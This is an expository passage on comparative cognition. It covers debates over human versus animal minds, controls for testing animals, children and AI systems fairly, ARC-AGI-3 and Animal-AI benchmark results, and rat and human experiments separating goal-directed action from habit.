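Some critics offered counterexamples. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton cited scrub-jays, which hide food and sometimes move it later. Jays that had once stolen another bird's food moved their own if another bird had watched them hide it. Jays that had watched others hide food, without a chance to steal it, didn't. Emery and Clayton concluded that the thieves were projecting their own experience onto the onlooker. But a jay that had learned "food hidden in view of another bird tends to disappear" might behave the same way without representing what the other bird has in mind. Emery and Clayton also cited a rook called Guillem, the only one of seven to solve every version of a task about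 getting food past a trap. When researchers repeated the task with seven new rooks, none passed the crucial version.

Other critics accepted the gap but disputed the explanation. José Luis Bermúdez complained that "relational reinterpretation" only redescribes what humans can do. Derek Bickerton thought that animals lack the kind of mental units such reasoning could work on, and that words supplied them in humans. Louise Barrett attributed much of the difference to things outside the head, such as the diagrams and other structures that people build to think with. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggested that animals might reason better about relations if they had the experiences that prepare children for it. Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, argued that human and animal minds look discontinuous because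 all our closest relatives have died out.

Penn and colleagues largely agree with that last point. They say in a footnote that all biological differences are ultimately a matter of degree, and that by "discontinuity" they mean a large gap between humans and every other *living* species. They add that there would be no significant discontinuity if every organism that had ever lived were still alive. In *Darwin's triumph*, their response to critics, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) conclude that their hypothesis is closer to Darwin's view than to the views of many of their contemporaries.

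The title therefore suggests more disagreement with Darwin than the paper contains. Two systems can be far apart on the same scale, so a large gap isn't by itself a difference in kind. The interesting claim is about mechanism, and the baboon experiment supports it for one task, although with only two animals. It is much harder to show that no animal reasons about roles in any task, and some of the evidence for that is only that nobody has run the right test.

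Penn and colleagues found no evidence that any nonhuman animal understands how "grandmother of" relates to "mother of". The larger language models that Qin and colleagues tested could mostly work out such relations whatever names were used, so on this one capacity they look closer to people than to baboons. This doesn't show whether people also do it by combining separate links.

### Asking whether two capacities belong together

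Disputes like the one over the jays tend to stall in a way that the philosopher Alexandria Boyle describes in *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science* (2023). Researchers observe an animal or machine doing something that suggests a human capacity. Sceptics point out a difference from the human case. Optimists accept the difference but reply that the sceptics have defined the capacity too narrowly. After that, it is unclear what could settle the dispute.

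Rats will free a trapped cagemate even when they have to give something up to do it. Some researchers called this a form of empathy. Sceptics wanted proof that the rats were responding to the other rat's distress and would do whatever relieved it, including moving away. Someone who credits rats with empathy can answer that people often hug someone who would rather be left alone, and we still call that empathy.

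Boyle proposes that "do animals have capacity C?" should mean "does some capacity of theirs fall into the same natural kind as ours?" The proposal uses the philosopher P. D. Magnus's account, on which a category is a natural kind for a scientific domain if researchers couldn't explain and predict what happens in that domain equally well without it. The same label can then cover different kinds in different domains. For example, the bears of Alaska's ABC islands descend from both polar bears and brown bears. They can breed with polar bears, but they are brown and live like brown bears. A geneticist can therefore be right to count them as polar bears while an ecologist is right not to.

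If Boyle is right, the arguments persist partly because researchers need different categories for different purposes. Someone studying disorders of human empathy needs a category based on shared biology, while someone studying why empathy evolves needs one based on similar evolutionary pressures, which might include very distant species. The two could agree on every fact about rats and still give different answers. Disagreement also arises because researchers are often unsure what a capacity is, even in humans. For example, the "aha!" moment of insight may come from a special problem-solving process or may just be a feeling that accompanies several ordinary ones. Most kinds in psychology also have blurred edges, so some cases will be borderline however much we know.

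Boyle argues that comparing mechanisms instead of capacities raises the same problem. Two systems may remember events by the same mechanism if we describe it as a way of processing information, but by different mechanisms if we describe it in terms of brain cells. AlphaGo's simulation of future moves looks a little like imagining them, yet AlphaGo has no hippocampus, the brain region central to such imagining in humans. Cuttlefish don't have one either. The lack of a hippocampus matters a great deal to a neurologist, but perhaps not at all to someone trying to predict which systems will find surprising solutions.

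One objection is that this makes natural kinds depend on our interests. Boyle answers that our interests decide which domain we study, while the facts decide which categories work there. That seems right, but a domain is just a collection of objects and phenomena, so there are a great many of them. Someone determined to find that a machine shares a human capacity could probably find a domain where it does. As with choosing dimensions of agency, the remedy is to say what the comparison is for before looking at the results.

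### Tomasello's four types of agent

Penn and colleagues look for one big division, between humans and everything else, but Michael Tomasello finds several in *The Evolution of Agency*. He starts from the idea that evolution can't prepare an organism for everything it may meet. Some organisms therefore work as *feedback control systems*. They have a goal, perceive the situation, decide what to do about any difference between the two, and monitor whether their action is working. Tomasello distinguishes four types of agent by how this control is organised, which is what changed on the way to humans.

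| Type of agent | Ancestors that had it | Living stand-ins | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Early vertebrates | Lizards | Pursuing goals and adjusting to what is actually there |
| Intentional | Early mammals | Squirrels | An executive level that considers possible actions before choosing one |
| Rational | Early apes | Chimpanzees and other great apes | A further level that monitors the agent's own decision-making |
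| Socially normative, or shared | Early humans | People | Goals formed with others, and standards that apply to everyone in the group |

Tomasello distinguishes four types of agency and counts each successive type as a new kind of organisation, not just a larger amount of the previous one. A lizard can chase an insect and break off if the insect escapes. A squirrel can also compare two branches before it jumps. An ape can notice that it doesn't know enough to choose and go to look, and people can agree on a plan and hold each other to it.

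Feedback alone isn't enough for all this, because a thermostat has it. *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* argues that mid-twentieth-century cybernetics, which explained purpose as the correction of error through feedback, didn't fully explain how agents become less tied to their immediate surroundings. Tomasello's higher levels can be read as an attempt to explain this, since an animal that considers possible actions isn't simply reacting to what is in front of it.

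Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, recommends these architectures to people who want AI to be more human-like, which implies that AI systems lack at least some of this organisation. Language comes last in the evolutionary sequence, as a way for agents that already have several levels of control to coordinate with one another, whereas the developers of language models began with language. How much of the underlying organisation is missing depends on the system. A coding agent that runs its program, reads the error message and tries again has a feedback loop, though the harness supplies part of it. It is harder to tell whether anything in the agent monitors its own decisions.

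The order of the types is open to criticism because it follows only the line of descent that led to humans. Scrub-jays seem to remember where and when they hid a particular food, and cuttlefish seem to remember what they ate, where and when, although their lineages separated over 550 million years ago. If considering future possibilities makes an agent intentional, a jay may belong with the squirrels even though none of its ancestors was a mammal. Tomasello could accept this, since different lineages can evolve similar organisations independently. But then the sequence is a history of human ancestors, and we can't infer an animal's type from how closely it is related to us.

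Child development raises a further difficulty. Tomasello (2024), in *Agency and Cognitive Development*, proposes that infants begin as goal-directed agents who learn about what is actual. At 9 to 12 months they become intentional agents who can also imagine what is possible, and at three or four they become metacognitive agents who grasp what *must* or *ought to* be so. Toddlers therefore share goals with other people once they become intentional agents, about two years before they reach the metacognitive level, whereas in the evolutionary sequence sharing comes after that level. This doesn't refute the evolutionary history, since children needn't acquire abilities in the order their ancestors did, but it does suggest that sharing a goal doesn't require all the abilities of the type below it. Sharing would then be better treated as a separate dimension, as in Dung's kind of profile, than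 as the highest level in a sequence.

### Does reason change everything else?

Tomasello, like Penn and colleagues, starts with capacities that humans share with other animals and adds something to them. Penn and colleagues say explicitly that the human system evolved on top of older ones, which we still share with other animals, and reinterprets their output. The philosopher Matthew Boyle calls such views *additive* and thinks they are mistaken.

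On an additive view, a person perceives and desires in the same basic way as a dog, but also has reason, a separate capacity to inspect these perceptions and desires and sometimes overrule them. On Matthew Boyle's transformative view, being rational changes what perceiving and desiring are. When a person wants a slice of cake, they already see it as something there might be some point in eating, and they can be asked why. Because this desire is itself part of a life of giving and weighing reasons, it differs in kind from a dog's, though the dog's may be just as strong.

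He has two main arguments, both modelled on old objections to the idea that mind and body are separate things. The first, about interaction, is that if desire has nothing to do with reason, it can only push, and reason can only resist or give way. That describes someone struggling with a craving, but it is a poor description of someone who wants to visit a friend, sees no objection and goes, because that desire seems to give the person a reason to go. The second, about unity, is that if my reason oversees an animal's perceptions and desires, it is hard to see why I should think of that animal as *me* rather than as something I am in charge of.

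The arguments weaken a crude additive view, on which reason only monitors and controls an animal mind, but it is less clear that they weaken a more careful version. Two capacities can work closely together without either changing the other's basic nature, and an additive theorist can say that a desire gives a reason once a being able to weigh reasons has it. Infants also pose a problem for the transformative view. A baby can't yet give reasons, and it would be odd if its hunger became a new kind of state at around the age of three. Matthew Boyle can reply that "rational" describes the kind of creature humans are, including their young, but this makes the claim harder to test.

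Evidence about mechanisms may not settle the dispute. The same learning model fitted both rats and people best in the blocked maze, which seems to support the additive view. A defender of transformation would say that the model describes how people find a route but leaves out what it is for them to want to get there. The dispute also matters for AI design. If the additive view is right, an engineer might make a goal-pursuing system rational by adding a module that checks its decisions. That wouldn't be enough if rationality has to shape the system's goals and perceptions.

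### How small steps can lead to a new mechanism

Everyone in the dispute over animals accepts that human minds evolved gradually, but this doesn't rule out differences in kind. Gordon Burghardt, another of the commentators on Penn and colleagues, explained why using distinctions drawn by the philosopher Mortimer Adler. Some differences in kind are only apparent, because one animal has so little of a trait that it seems to have none. Others are real but rest on a continuous change underneath, as when water cools degree by degree and then freezes. Adler also allowed for radical differences that no continuous change could produce, and considered human language and thought an example. Burghardt rejects that, and thinks Penn and colleagues would too. He reads them as claiming the second type of difference, which is real but rests on continuous change.

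Bridgeman's loop shows how a brain might cross such a threshold. Suppose that each time a thought goes round, it comes back with $g$ times its previous strength. After $n$ rounds its strength is

$$x_n = g^n x_0.$$

With $g = 0.9$, about 12% of the thought's original strength is left after 20 rounds. With $g = 1.1$, the thought is nearly seven times as strong as at the start, though in a real brain something would stop the growth. These numbers are invented, but evolution could cover the difference between 0.9 and 1.1 in small steps. Once $g$ passes 1, an animal that had only passing thoughts can keep one going and build on it.

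Evolution can also copy a part and change the copy. Bridgeman notes that new functions often begin when genes duplicate, because one copy can change while the other keeps doing its original job. Penn and colleagues favour a similar account. They describe a computer model, LISA, in which a simpler system stores memories and an additional system tracks who fills which role. It was hard to build, which they take as a sign that reasoning about roles didn't arise merely because brains got bigger.

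The intermediate stages would show whether a human ability grew steadily or a new way of producing it took over, but most of the species at those stages are extinct. Children under five sometimes fail versions of the scale-model task that depend on position alone, which is suggestive, but children are an imperfect substitute for those species. Artificial networks leave a better record, because developers can save a network at many points in its training, or train the same design at several sizes, and then look inside each version to see how the ability developed.

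## How to test animals, people and machines fairly

Most of what we know about animals and machines still comes from giving them tasks and observing what they do. Psychologists distinguish *competence*, the capacity a subject has, from *performance*, its behaviour on a particular test. A subject can have the capacity but fail the test for an unrelated reason, or lack the capacity but pass in some other way. Researchers have misinterpreted both kinds of result, first with animals and now with AI systems.

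### Misleading failures and misleading successes

Early studies led psychologists to conclude that dogs lack *object permanence*, the ability to keep track of things they can't see. An experimenter hid a treat in a container, moved the container to a place out of the dog's sight, left the treat there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the treat. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz write in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (2025) that the task was at fault, because the dogs were following the container instead of the treat. Several other tasks now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

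Language models have had similar trouble with long sums. Software splits a long number into several tokens before the model receives it. If it splits from the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 34567 becomes 345 and 67, so the digits to be added together don't line up. If it splits from the right, both numbers end in the token 567. Voudouris and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Singh and Strouse in which splitting from the right greatly improved the models' answers, so the models could add better than their earlier scores had suggested.

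Clever Hans, a horse who answered arithmetic problems in the 1900s by tapping his hoof, is the classic example of a misleading success. He couldn't do arithmetic, but he was good at reading people. His owner was giving him tiny cues without knowing it, and Hans stopped tapping when the owner's posture changed.

Voudouris and colleagues compare Hans to neural networks that name the objects in photographs, sometimes more accurately than people. Changes to a picture that no person would notice can make such a network fail, because it relies mostly on superficial features such as texture. Unlike Hans, who couldn't add, the network can do its task on ordinary photographs, but its errors on the altered pictures show that it uses a different mechanism from ours.

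### Four controls

An experimenter should first check that the subject can understand the task. One way is to give it a version that uses the same materials but doesn't require the capacity being tested. Müller and colleagues did this with dogs in 2014, and found that using a container made the dogs do worse even when they could see where the treat went. In a navigation task, an experimenter might ask a language model to state where the walls are before asking it to find a way round them.

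This check also limits excuses. Anyone who believes a subject has a capacity can blame a failure on the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that researchers have regularly explained failed replications of work on chimpanzees' understanding of other minds by pointing to changes in the experimental setting. Sometimes they are right, but such an explanation should predict something, as the one about dogs did. If a distraction caused the failure, the subject should improve without it.

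The experimenter should then vary the task. A subject that has the capacity should still cope when the colours, names or positions change but the problem stays the same. It also helps to record the whole pattern of a subject's errors, limits and biases, as well as its successes. The psychologist Alex Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach, which is called *signature testing*. For example, Peter Battaglia and colleagues built a computer model of how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. The model reproduced people's illusions and biases as well as their correct answers, which is much better evidence of a similar process than accuracy alone.

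A third control is to state a simpler rival explanation and work out where its predictions differ. If Hans was doing arithmetic, it shouldn't have mattered whether the questioner knew the answer, but if he was reading the questioner, he should have failed whenever the questioner didn't know. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst used questioners who didn't know the answer, Hans failed. Outcome devaluation, the standard test for separating goals from habits, works the same way. Researchers have to state the rival explanation's prediction before they see the result. Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers complain that sceptics about chimpanzees explain each new result by a new learned rule, which they think of only afterwards.

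Finally, people should take the same test under the same conditions as the animals and machines. People usually get spoken instructions, animals get weeks of training with food, and a language model gets a paragraph of text. Some of these differences are unavoidable, since a rat can't understand spoken instructions. But the experimenter can give every subject the same view of the problem, the same number of attempts and the same chance to practise, and can report any remaining differences. Testing people also helps the experimenter interpret failures, because if healthy adults often fail, a failure by a crow or a chatbot doesn't show that it lacks something people have.

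### Morgan's canon and the flattering view of people

The best-known rule for choosing between explanations is *Morgan's canon*, which comes from the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. As psychologists usually understand it, when two or more explanations are plausible, they should prefer the one that appeals to "lower" mental faculties. In practice, this has often meant preferring associative learning, in which an animal learns to link two events or repeats whatever brought a reward.

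Many philosophers reject the canon. It is often unclear which faculty is the lower one, and an explanation that is simple in one respect can be complicated in another. For example, the hypothesis that chimpanzees have some grasp of what others see assumes a more sophisticated mind, but it explains many experiments at once, while the alternative needs a separate rule for each. Irina Mikhalevich adds that if researchers choose association whenever the evidence fits both explanations equally well, association will appear to be everywhere, which will then look like a reason to choose it again.

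Simon Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich read Morgan differently. They point out that he explicitly rejected simplicity as a criterion and argued from evolution that higher faculties should be rarer because they develop out of lower ones. That is a better argument, but it doesn't carry over to AI, because a language model has no such ancestry. We have to rely instead on what we know about its training. Memorisation is often a likely explanation of a model's success because the model was trained on a vast amount of text that may include the answer, not because memorisation is a simple explanation.

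It is just as easy to underrate animals by measuring them against an exaggerated idea of human intelligence, a habit the philosopher Cameron Buckner named *anthropofabulation*. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth argues that simple, unconscious and sometimes irrational processes explain a good deal of human behaviour too. People also make mistakes when they add ten-digit numbers in their heads, but this doesn't show that they can't add.

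The choice of method can introduce the same bias. Wong distinguishes an *architectural* approach to agency, which starts from systems that are clearly agents and asks what in their organisation makes them agents, from a *behavioural* approach, which resembles a biologist's first encounter with a new species. If the clear cases are all adult humans, the architectural approach may make reason a requirement for acting at all, which would rule out infants and rats before anyone has tested them. The behavioural approach avoids this, but researchers who use it are more easily fooled by another case like Clever Hans. It seems best to start with behaviour and examine a system's internal organisation when two explanations predict the same behaviour.

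### Problems peculiar to AI

Unlike a rat, a language model may have read about the water maze and other classic animal experiments, which are described in many books and articles. It may therefore recognise a text version and recall how the subject is supposed to behave. Modern benchmarks also leak into training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes puzzle tests for AI, gives an example in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Its earlier puzzles used coloured grids, which models received as numbers. The foundation gave some of these puzzles to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think without naming the test or saying which number stood for which colour. In its reasoning, the model still correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta.

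This strongly suggests that the training data included puzzles of this type, though not that the model had memorised the answers. The foundation thinks the model had practised on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, check its solutions automatically and train it on the reasoning that worked, perhaps millions of times. Even secret test problems are then too similar to the practice problems to show how the model handles new ones. The remedy is to make the secret problems different in kind from the published ones.

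Self-reports are a second problem. Psychologists can ask people why they did something. In an influential account that Wong describes, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the agent can answer "Why?" about it from the first-person perspective. A language model will nearly always have an answer, because it learned from text in which people explain themselves. It would give much the same answer whether or not the stated reason influenced what it did. Its report is evidence only if it predicts something that human text wouldn't, such as how that particular model will behave on a later trial. Opt-out tests, which let a subject decline a difficult question, don't rely on words.

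It is also unclear who or what is taking the test. With a dog, there is one animal in the room. With a language model, the subject could be any of four things:

- The *weights*, which every copy shares. They do nothing until someone runs them.
- One *running instance*, with its own conversation so far.
- The *character* the model is playing, for instance a cautious assistant. Different instructions can produce a reckless character from the same weights.
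- The *model plus its harness*.

A test of an AI system can be about the model's weights, a single instance, or the character the model is playing, and each supports a different conclusion. If an instance works out a new game and then loses the record of it, the instance learned something but the weights stayed the same. If a model answers that it would never take a risk, it may only be describing the character in its instructions, so the experimenter should repeat the question with several different characters. A hundred runs of one model show how much that one system varies, so they aren't equivalent to tests of a hundred rats. Only tests of other models can show whether the result holds for language models in general.

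Animal researchers face a milder version of the harness problem. Captive apes raised around people learn to point and to use some signs, which wild apes don't do. Those are real abilities of the apes, but they depend on surroundings that people provided.

### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation's latest test, ARC-AGI-3, shows how much these choices can matter. It consists of 135 small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. A model learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game and should win, so it has to discover what the controls do and what winning involves. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Only 25 are public, and the other 110 are designed to work differently.

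The designers used several of the controls described above. The first level of each game is easy, so that players can see how the game works. On later levels, random play must almost never succeed. Ten members of the public attempted each game, with no training, in 90-minute sessions.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, while the best model at the March 2026 release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The two figures don't measure the same thing. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten people finished it, so the 100% was guaranteed in advance and doesn't mean that a typical person solves every game. The models' figure is a score for efficiency. If $h$ is the human baseline for a level, measured in actions, and $a$ is the number of actions the model took, the score for the level is

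$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap slightly above 1, and an unfinished level scores 0. A player who needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one who needs ten times as many gets 1%.

The baseline is roughly the median among people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. It was stricter at launch, when The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that it was the second-best of ten players. On the scores published then, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% and Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had a reason to want a low human figure, but one would expect the formula to give a result well below 100%. The models of March 2026 scored far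 below even 48%.

Part of the later improvement came from the harness. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded its model's private reasoning after every move, keeping only the moves and some brief notes, and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol, keeping its reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it, and the score roughly tripled. In September, ARC Prize tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, with both setups.

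| Model | Games | What the model keeps between moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Its visible notes and recent moves | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Its reasoning too, with older material summarised | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Notes it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Its reasoning too, with older material summarised | 99.9% |

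(Semi-private games are secret, but the foundation uses them to test models over the developers' own servers, so there is a small risk of a leak.)

Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the comparison combines the effects of a better model and a change in its memory. With its extra reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% on the more generous harness, well above its best result on the standard one.

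Which harness is fairer depends on the comparison. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defends the standard one as a like-for-like way to rank models from different companies. Even that use is open to dispute, because the same interface can suit one model better than another. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a disagreement over whether ARC Prize had used an older interface that lacked some features. For a comparison with people, the harness that keeps the model's reasoning seems fairer, since the human players could remember their plans from one move to the next. The 62.7% partly measures how well Astra writes notes that it can use after forgetting everything else. Letting the model write and run programs would give it an unfair advantage, because the human players had no such tools.

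On the more generous harness, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines after machines could finish the games. But the measure counts only moves in the game, not the computing between them. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while a person received about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for a success.

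Other companies soon caught up. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These results probably come from the more generous kind of harness, since the page lists Astra's model family at 99.95%. But an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored only 5.81% on the games, despite scoring 94.5% on the foundation's first set of static puzzles.

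The best AI systems now seem able to explore a new situation and work out a goal, at least in small worlds with fixed rules. Eight months earlier, in March, someone could have taken a score below 1% as a sign that AI systems lacked this capacity. The scores don't show whether these systems do it the way people do. Errors would be more informative. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses 160 replays to examine how two weaker models went wrong, but a model that scores 100% leaves few errors to compare with people's.

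### The Animal-AI Environment

ARC-AGI-3 was designed for people and machines, while the Animal-AI Environment is based on experiments on animals. An AI system controls a simple creature that looks for food among walls, ramps and boxes in a simulated three-dimensional arena. In 2019 the test set contained 300 tasks in 12 categories, including tool use, delayed gratification, judging quantities, and working out where food is by elimination. Because the tasks need no language, a system can't pass by repeating what people have written about them. Developers who entered the 2019 competition could train their systems in the arena but didn't see the tests beforehand.

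In 2022, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues gave tasks from this set to children aged 6 to 10 and compared them with trained AI systems. The two groups did about equally well at basic navigation, but the children did better when food went out of sight or when they had to take a detour to reach it. The navigation results provide a check on the first control, because they suggest that the systems could see the arena and steer. Their failures on the harder tasks are therefore more likely to reflect a missing ability than trouble with seeing or steering.

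The children had also spent at least six years among real objects, while the systems knew only the arena. That doesn't matter when comparing what each can do now, but it makes the result a poor guide to which learns faster. Language models have a different advantage, because they have learned from a great deal of writing about objects. Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, let several of them control the creature without special training. The models could complete some of the tasks, but children did better. Those models are much older than the ones that solved ARC-AGI-3, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison to learn much about current systems.

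## Goal-directed control and habit

One rat may press a lever for food because it wants the food and knows that pressing produces it. Another may have learned only that pressing is a good thing to do in that box. Psychologists tell them apart by changing how much the rats value the food and watching whether the pressing changes. In Dung's agency profile, only the first rat has a high level of goal-directedness.

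### Two ways to choose an action

Under *habitual control*, a system stores a value for each action, written $Q(a)$, which reflects how well the action has paid so far. After each attempt it moves that value towards the reward $r$ it has just received:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,[\,r - Q(a)\,]$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the step. $Q(a)$ does not record whether the reward was food, sugar or money.

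Under *goal-directed control*, the system keeps two things apart: how likely each outcome $o$ is after the action, $P(o \mid a)$, and what that outcome is worth now, $V(o)$. It combines them only when it has to choose:

$$\text{computed value of } a = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,V(o)$$

Suppose a lever yields food 80% of the time and a chain yields sugar 90% of the time. Food is worth 10 to a hungry rat and sugar is worth 6. The lever's computed value is 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the chain's is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. With enough practice, the stored values settle at about the same figures, so a rat prefers the lever whether it uses computed or stored values. Now suppose the food loses all its value while the rat is away from the lever.

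| | Lever, stored value | Lever, computed value | Chain, either way | Habitual rat chooses | Goal-directed rat chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 8 | 8 | 5.4 | Lever | Lever |
| Food now worthless | 8 | 0 | 5.4 | Lever | Chain |
| After four more presses, with $\alpha = 0.1$ | 5.2 | 0 | 5.4 | Chain | Chain |

The computed value drops to 0 at once. The stored value stays at 8 until the rat presses again and gets nothing it wants. After four such presses the habitual rat switches too, and the two rats behave alike again.

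A model-free learner uses stored values, while a model-based learner computes values. A model-based learner can search many steps ahead, though one step is enough here. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that model-based learners act for reasons. Using stored values takes less computation and works well as long as the outcomes keep their value.

### Devaluing the outcome

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran what became the standard test. It had three stages:

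1. *Training.* Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food. They also received a second type that didn't depend on pressing.
2. *Devaluation.* The experimenters gave one group an aversion to the food from the lever, by making the rats ill after they ate it. The control group got an aversion to the free food instead.
3. *Test.* The rats could press the lever again, but pressing produced nothing.

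The rats that had developed an aversion to the food delivered by the lever pressed the lever less than the control group did. Both groups had been ill and had developed an aversion to a food, so neither sickness nor a general loss of appetite can explain the difference. Further tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The third stage has to run without food. If pressing still delivered pellets, the unpleasant pellets would lower the value that even a habitual rat had stored for pressing, and its habit would look goal-directed. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two facts it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that the pellets are now unpleasant. Pressing declines in both groups because it no longer produces food, so the evidence is the difference between the groups.

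A rat can also fail the test without having a habit if it hasn't yet discovered that the food is now bad. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which thirsty rats earned sugar solution and then received a single injection that made them ill. The rats reduced their lever pressing only if they had tasted the sugar again before the test. Until they tasted it, $V(o)$ seems to have kept its old value.

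Rescorla found an effect without the extra tasting. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the result depended on how close the action was to the reward, so they trained rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as a lever press and then a chain pull. After one illness, the rats performed the second action less often but the first as often as before. Tasting the sugar again reduced the first action and left the second unchanged. Balleine and colleagues attribute the change in the second action to a *Pavlovian* process, in which learned signals of food directly encourage or discourage nearby responses. If they are right, a drop in the last action before a reward is weaker evidence of goal-directed control than it appears.

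### What practice does

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* recounts a series of studies, beginning with Adams's experiments in the early 1980s, in which moderately trained rats stopped pressing a lever for a devalued food while extensively trained rats kept pressing. The usual explanation is that repetition shifts the balance from a goal-directed system to a habit system. Experiments that damage particular parts of a rat's brain support the idea that there are two systems.

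The amount of practice alone doesn't determine whether an action becomes insensitive to devaluation. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* lists many studies in which well-practised actions stayed sensitive, including a classic one with two actions and two foods. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had trained for at least 100 sessions still pressed less for alcohol when they had just been drinking it. But in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, mice with two levers and two rewards did become insensitive after long training. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats became insensitive within a few sessions when the appearance of the lever signalled the start of each trial. A cue that reliably signals the chance to act may matter as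 much as thousands of repetitions.

### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Devaluation changes $V(o)$. The second standard test, *contingency degradation*, changes what the action contributes. Once an animal has learned to press for food, the experimenter starts to deliver the same food whether or not it presses. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* gives the typical result, which is that the animal presses less. One can write the contribution of pressing as

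$$\Delta P = P(o \mid \text{press}) - P(o \mid \text{no press}).$$

In the lever example, this difference is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. If food arrives 80% of the time whether or not the rat presses, the difference is 0. The computed value of pressing is still 8, but so is the value of sitting still, which takes less effort. A habitual rat keeps pressing for a while because food still follows its presses.

Passing the devaluation test doesn't prove that an animal searches through a model. The successor representation multiplies its expected visits by the current rewards, so its values change as soon as a reward does. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that it could explain the classic devaluation results as well as model-based control does. This explanation is worth taking seriously because the successor representation was the best fit for most human and rat trials in the blocked maze. It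 should fail when the route changes and the rewards stay the same, because its stored expected visits are then out of date. By the definition used here, it is still goal-directed, because it represents what an action leads to separately from what that outcome is worth.

### Which animals pass

Most of this evidence comes from rats, but mice also pass the test. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed less for a flavoured drink when they had just had free access to it than when they had been drinking another flavour. Related work on monkeys includes studies of the brain areas that represent the value of outcomes.

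Dung says it is unclear how widespread goal-directed control is among animals. There is little evidence of it in fish, insects and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish), and flexible behaviour alone doesn't establish it. A bee that abandons a flower when the nectar runs out has visited the empty flower, so a fall in the flower's stored value would explain the change. An experimenter would have to make one kind of sugar unattractive to the bee away from the flowers, then see which of two flowers, each associated with a different sugar, the bee tries when both are empty. The cuttlefish's memory for past meals might supply the $P(o \mid a)$ half of the calculation, but an experiment would need to test whether it uses that memory once a food has lost its value.

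### People

After short training, people behave much like moderately trained rats. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes an experiment by Valentin and colleagues in which people learned two actions, each for a different food, and then ate one of the foods until they wanted no more. In a test without rewards, they chose the action for that food less often.

Getting people to fail has proved much harder. An experiment by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009 seemed to succeed. Its 31 participants pressed keys for snacks on either one day or three days, and the three-day group kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits through longer training, including two repeats of Tricomi's experiment. In another of the five, 74 students practised pressing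 foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists, with either two or 33 trials for each signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students. The extra practice didn't make them more likely to keep protecting that wrist.

Two more groups failed to reproduce Tricomi's result, but they concluded that one day of training might be enough to form a habit, because most of their participants kept pressing for the devalued food after one day as well as after three. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of these people simply still wanted the food, since they didn't have to eat it on the spot and could save it for later. In a new version with 107 participants, the devalued outcome cost people money. Three days of training had no more effect than one, and most people behaved in a goal-directed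 way. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the change, and the devaluation had generally worked less well on them. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same link between weak devaluation and apparent habit when they reanalysed the two earlier datasets, so their explanation now looks like the better one.

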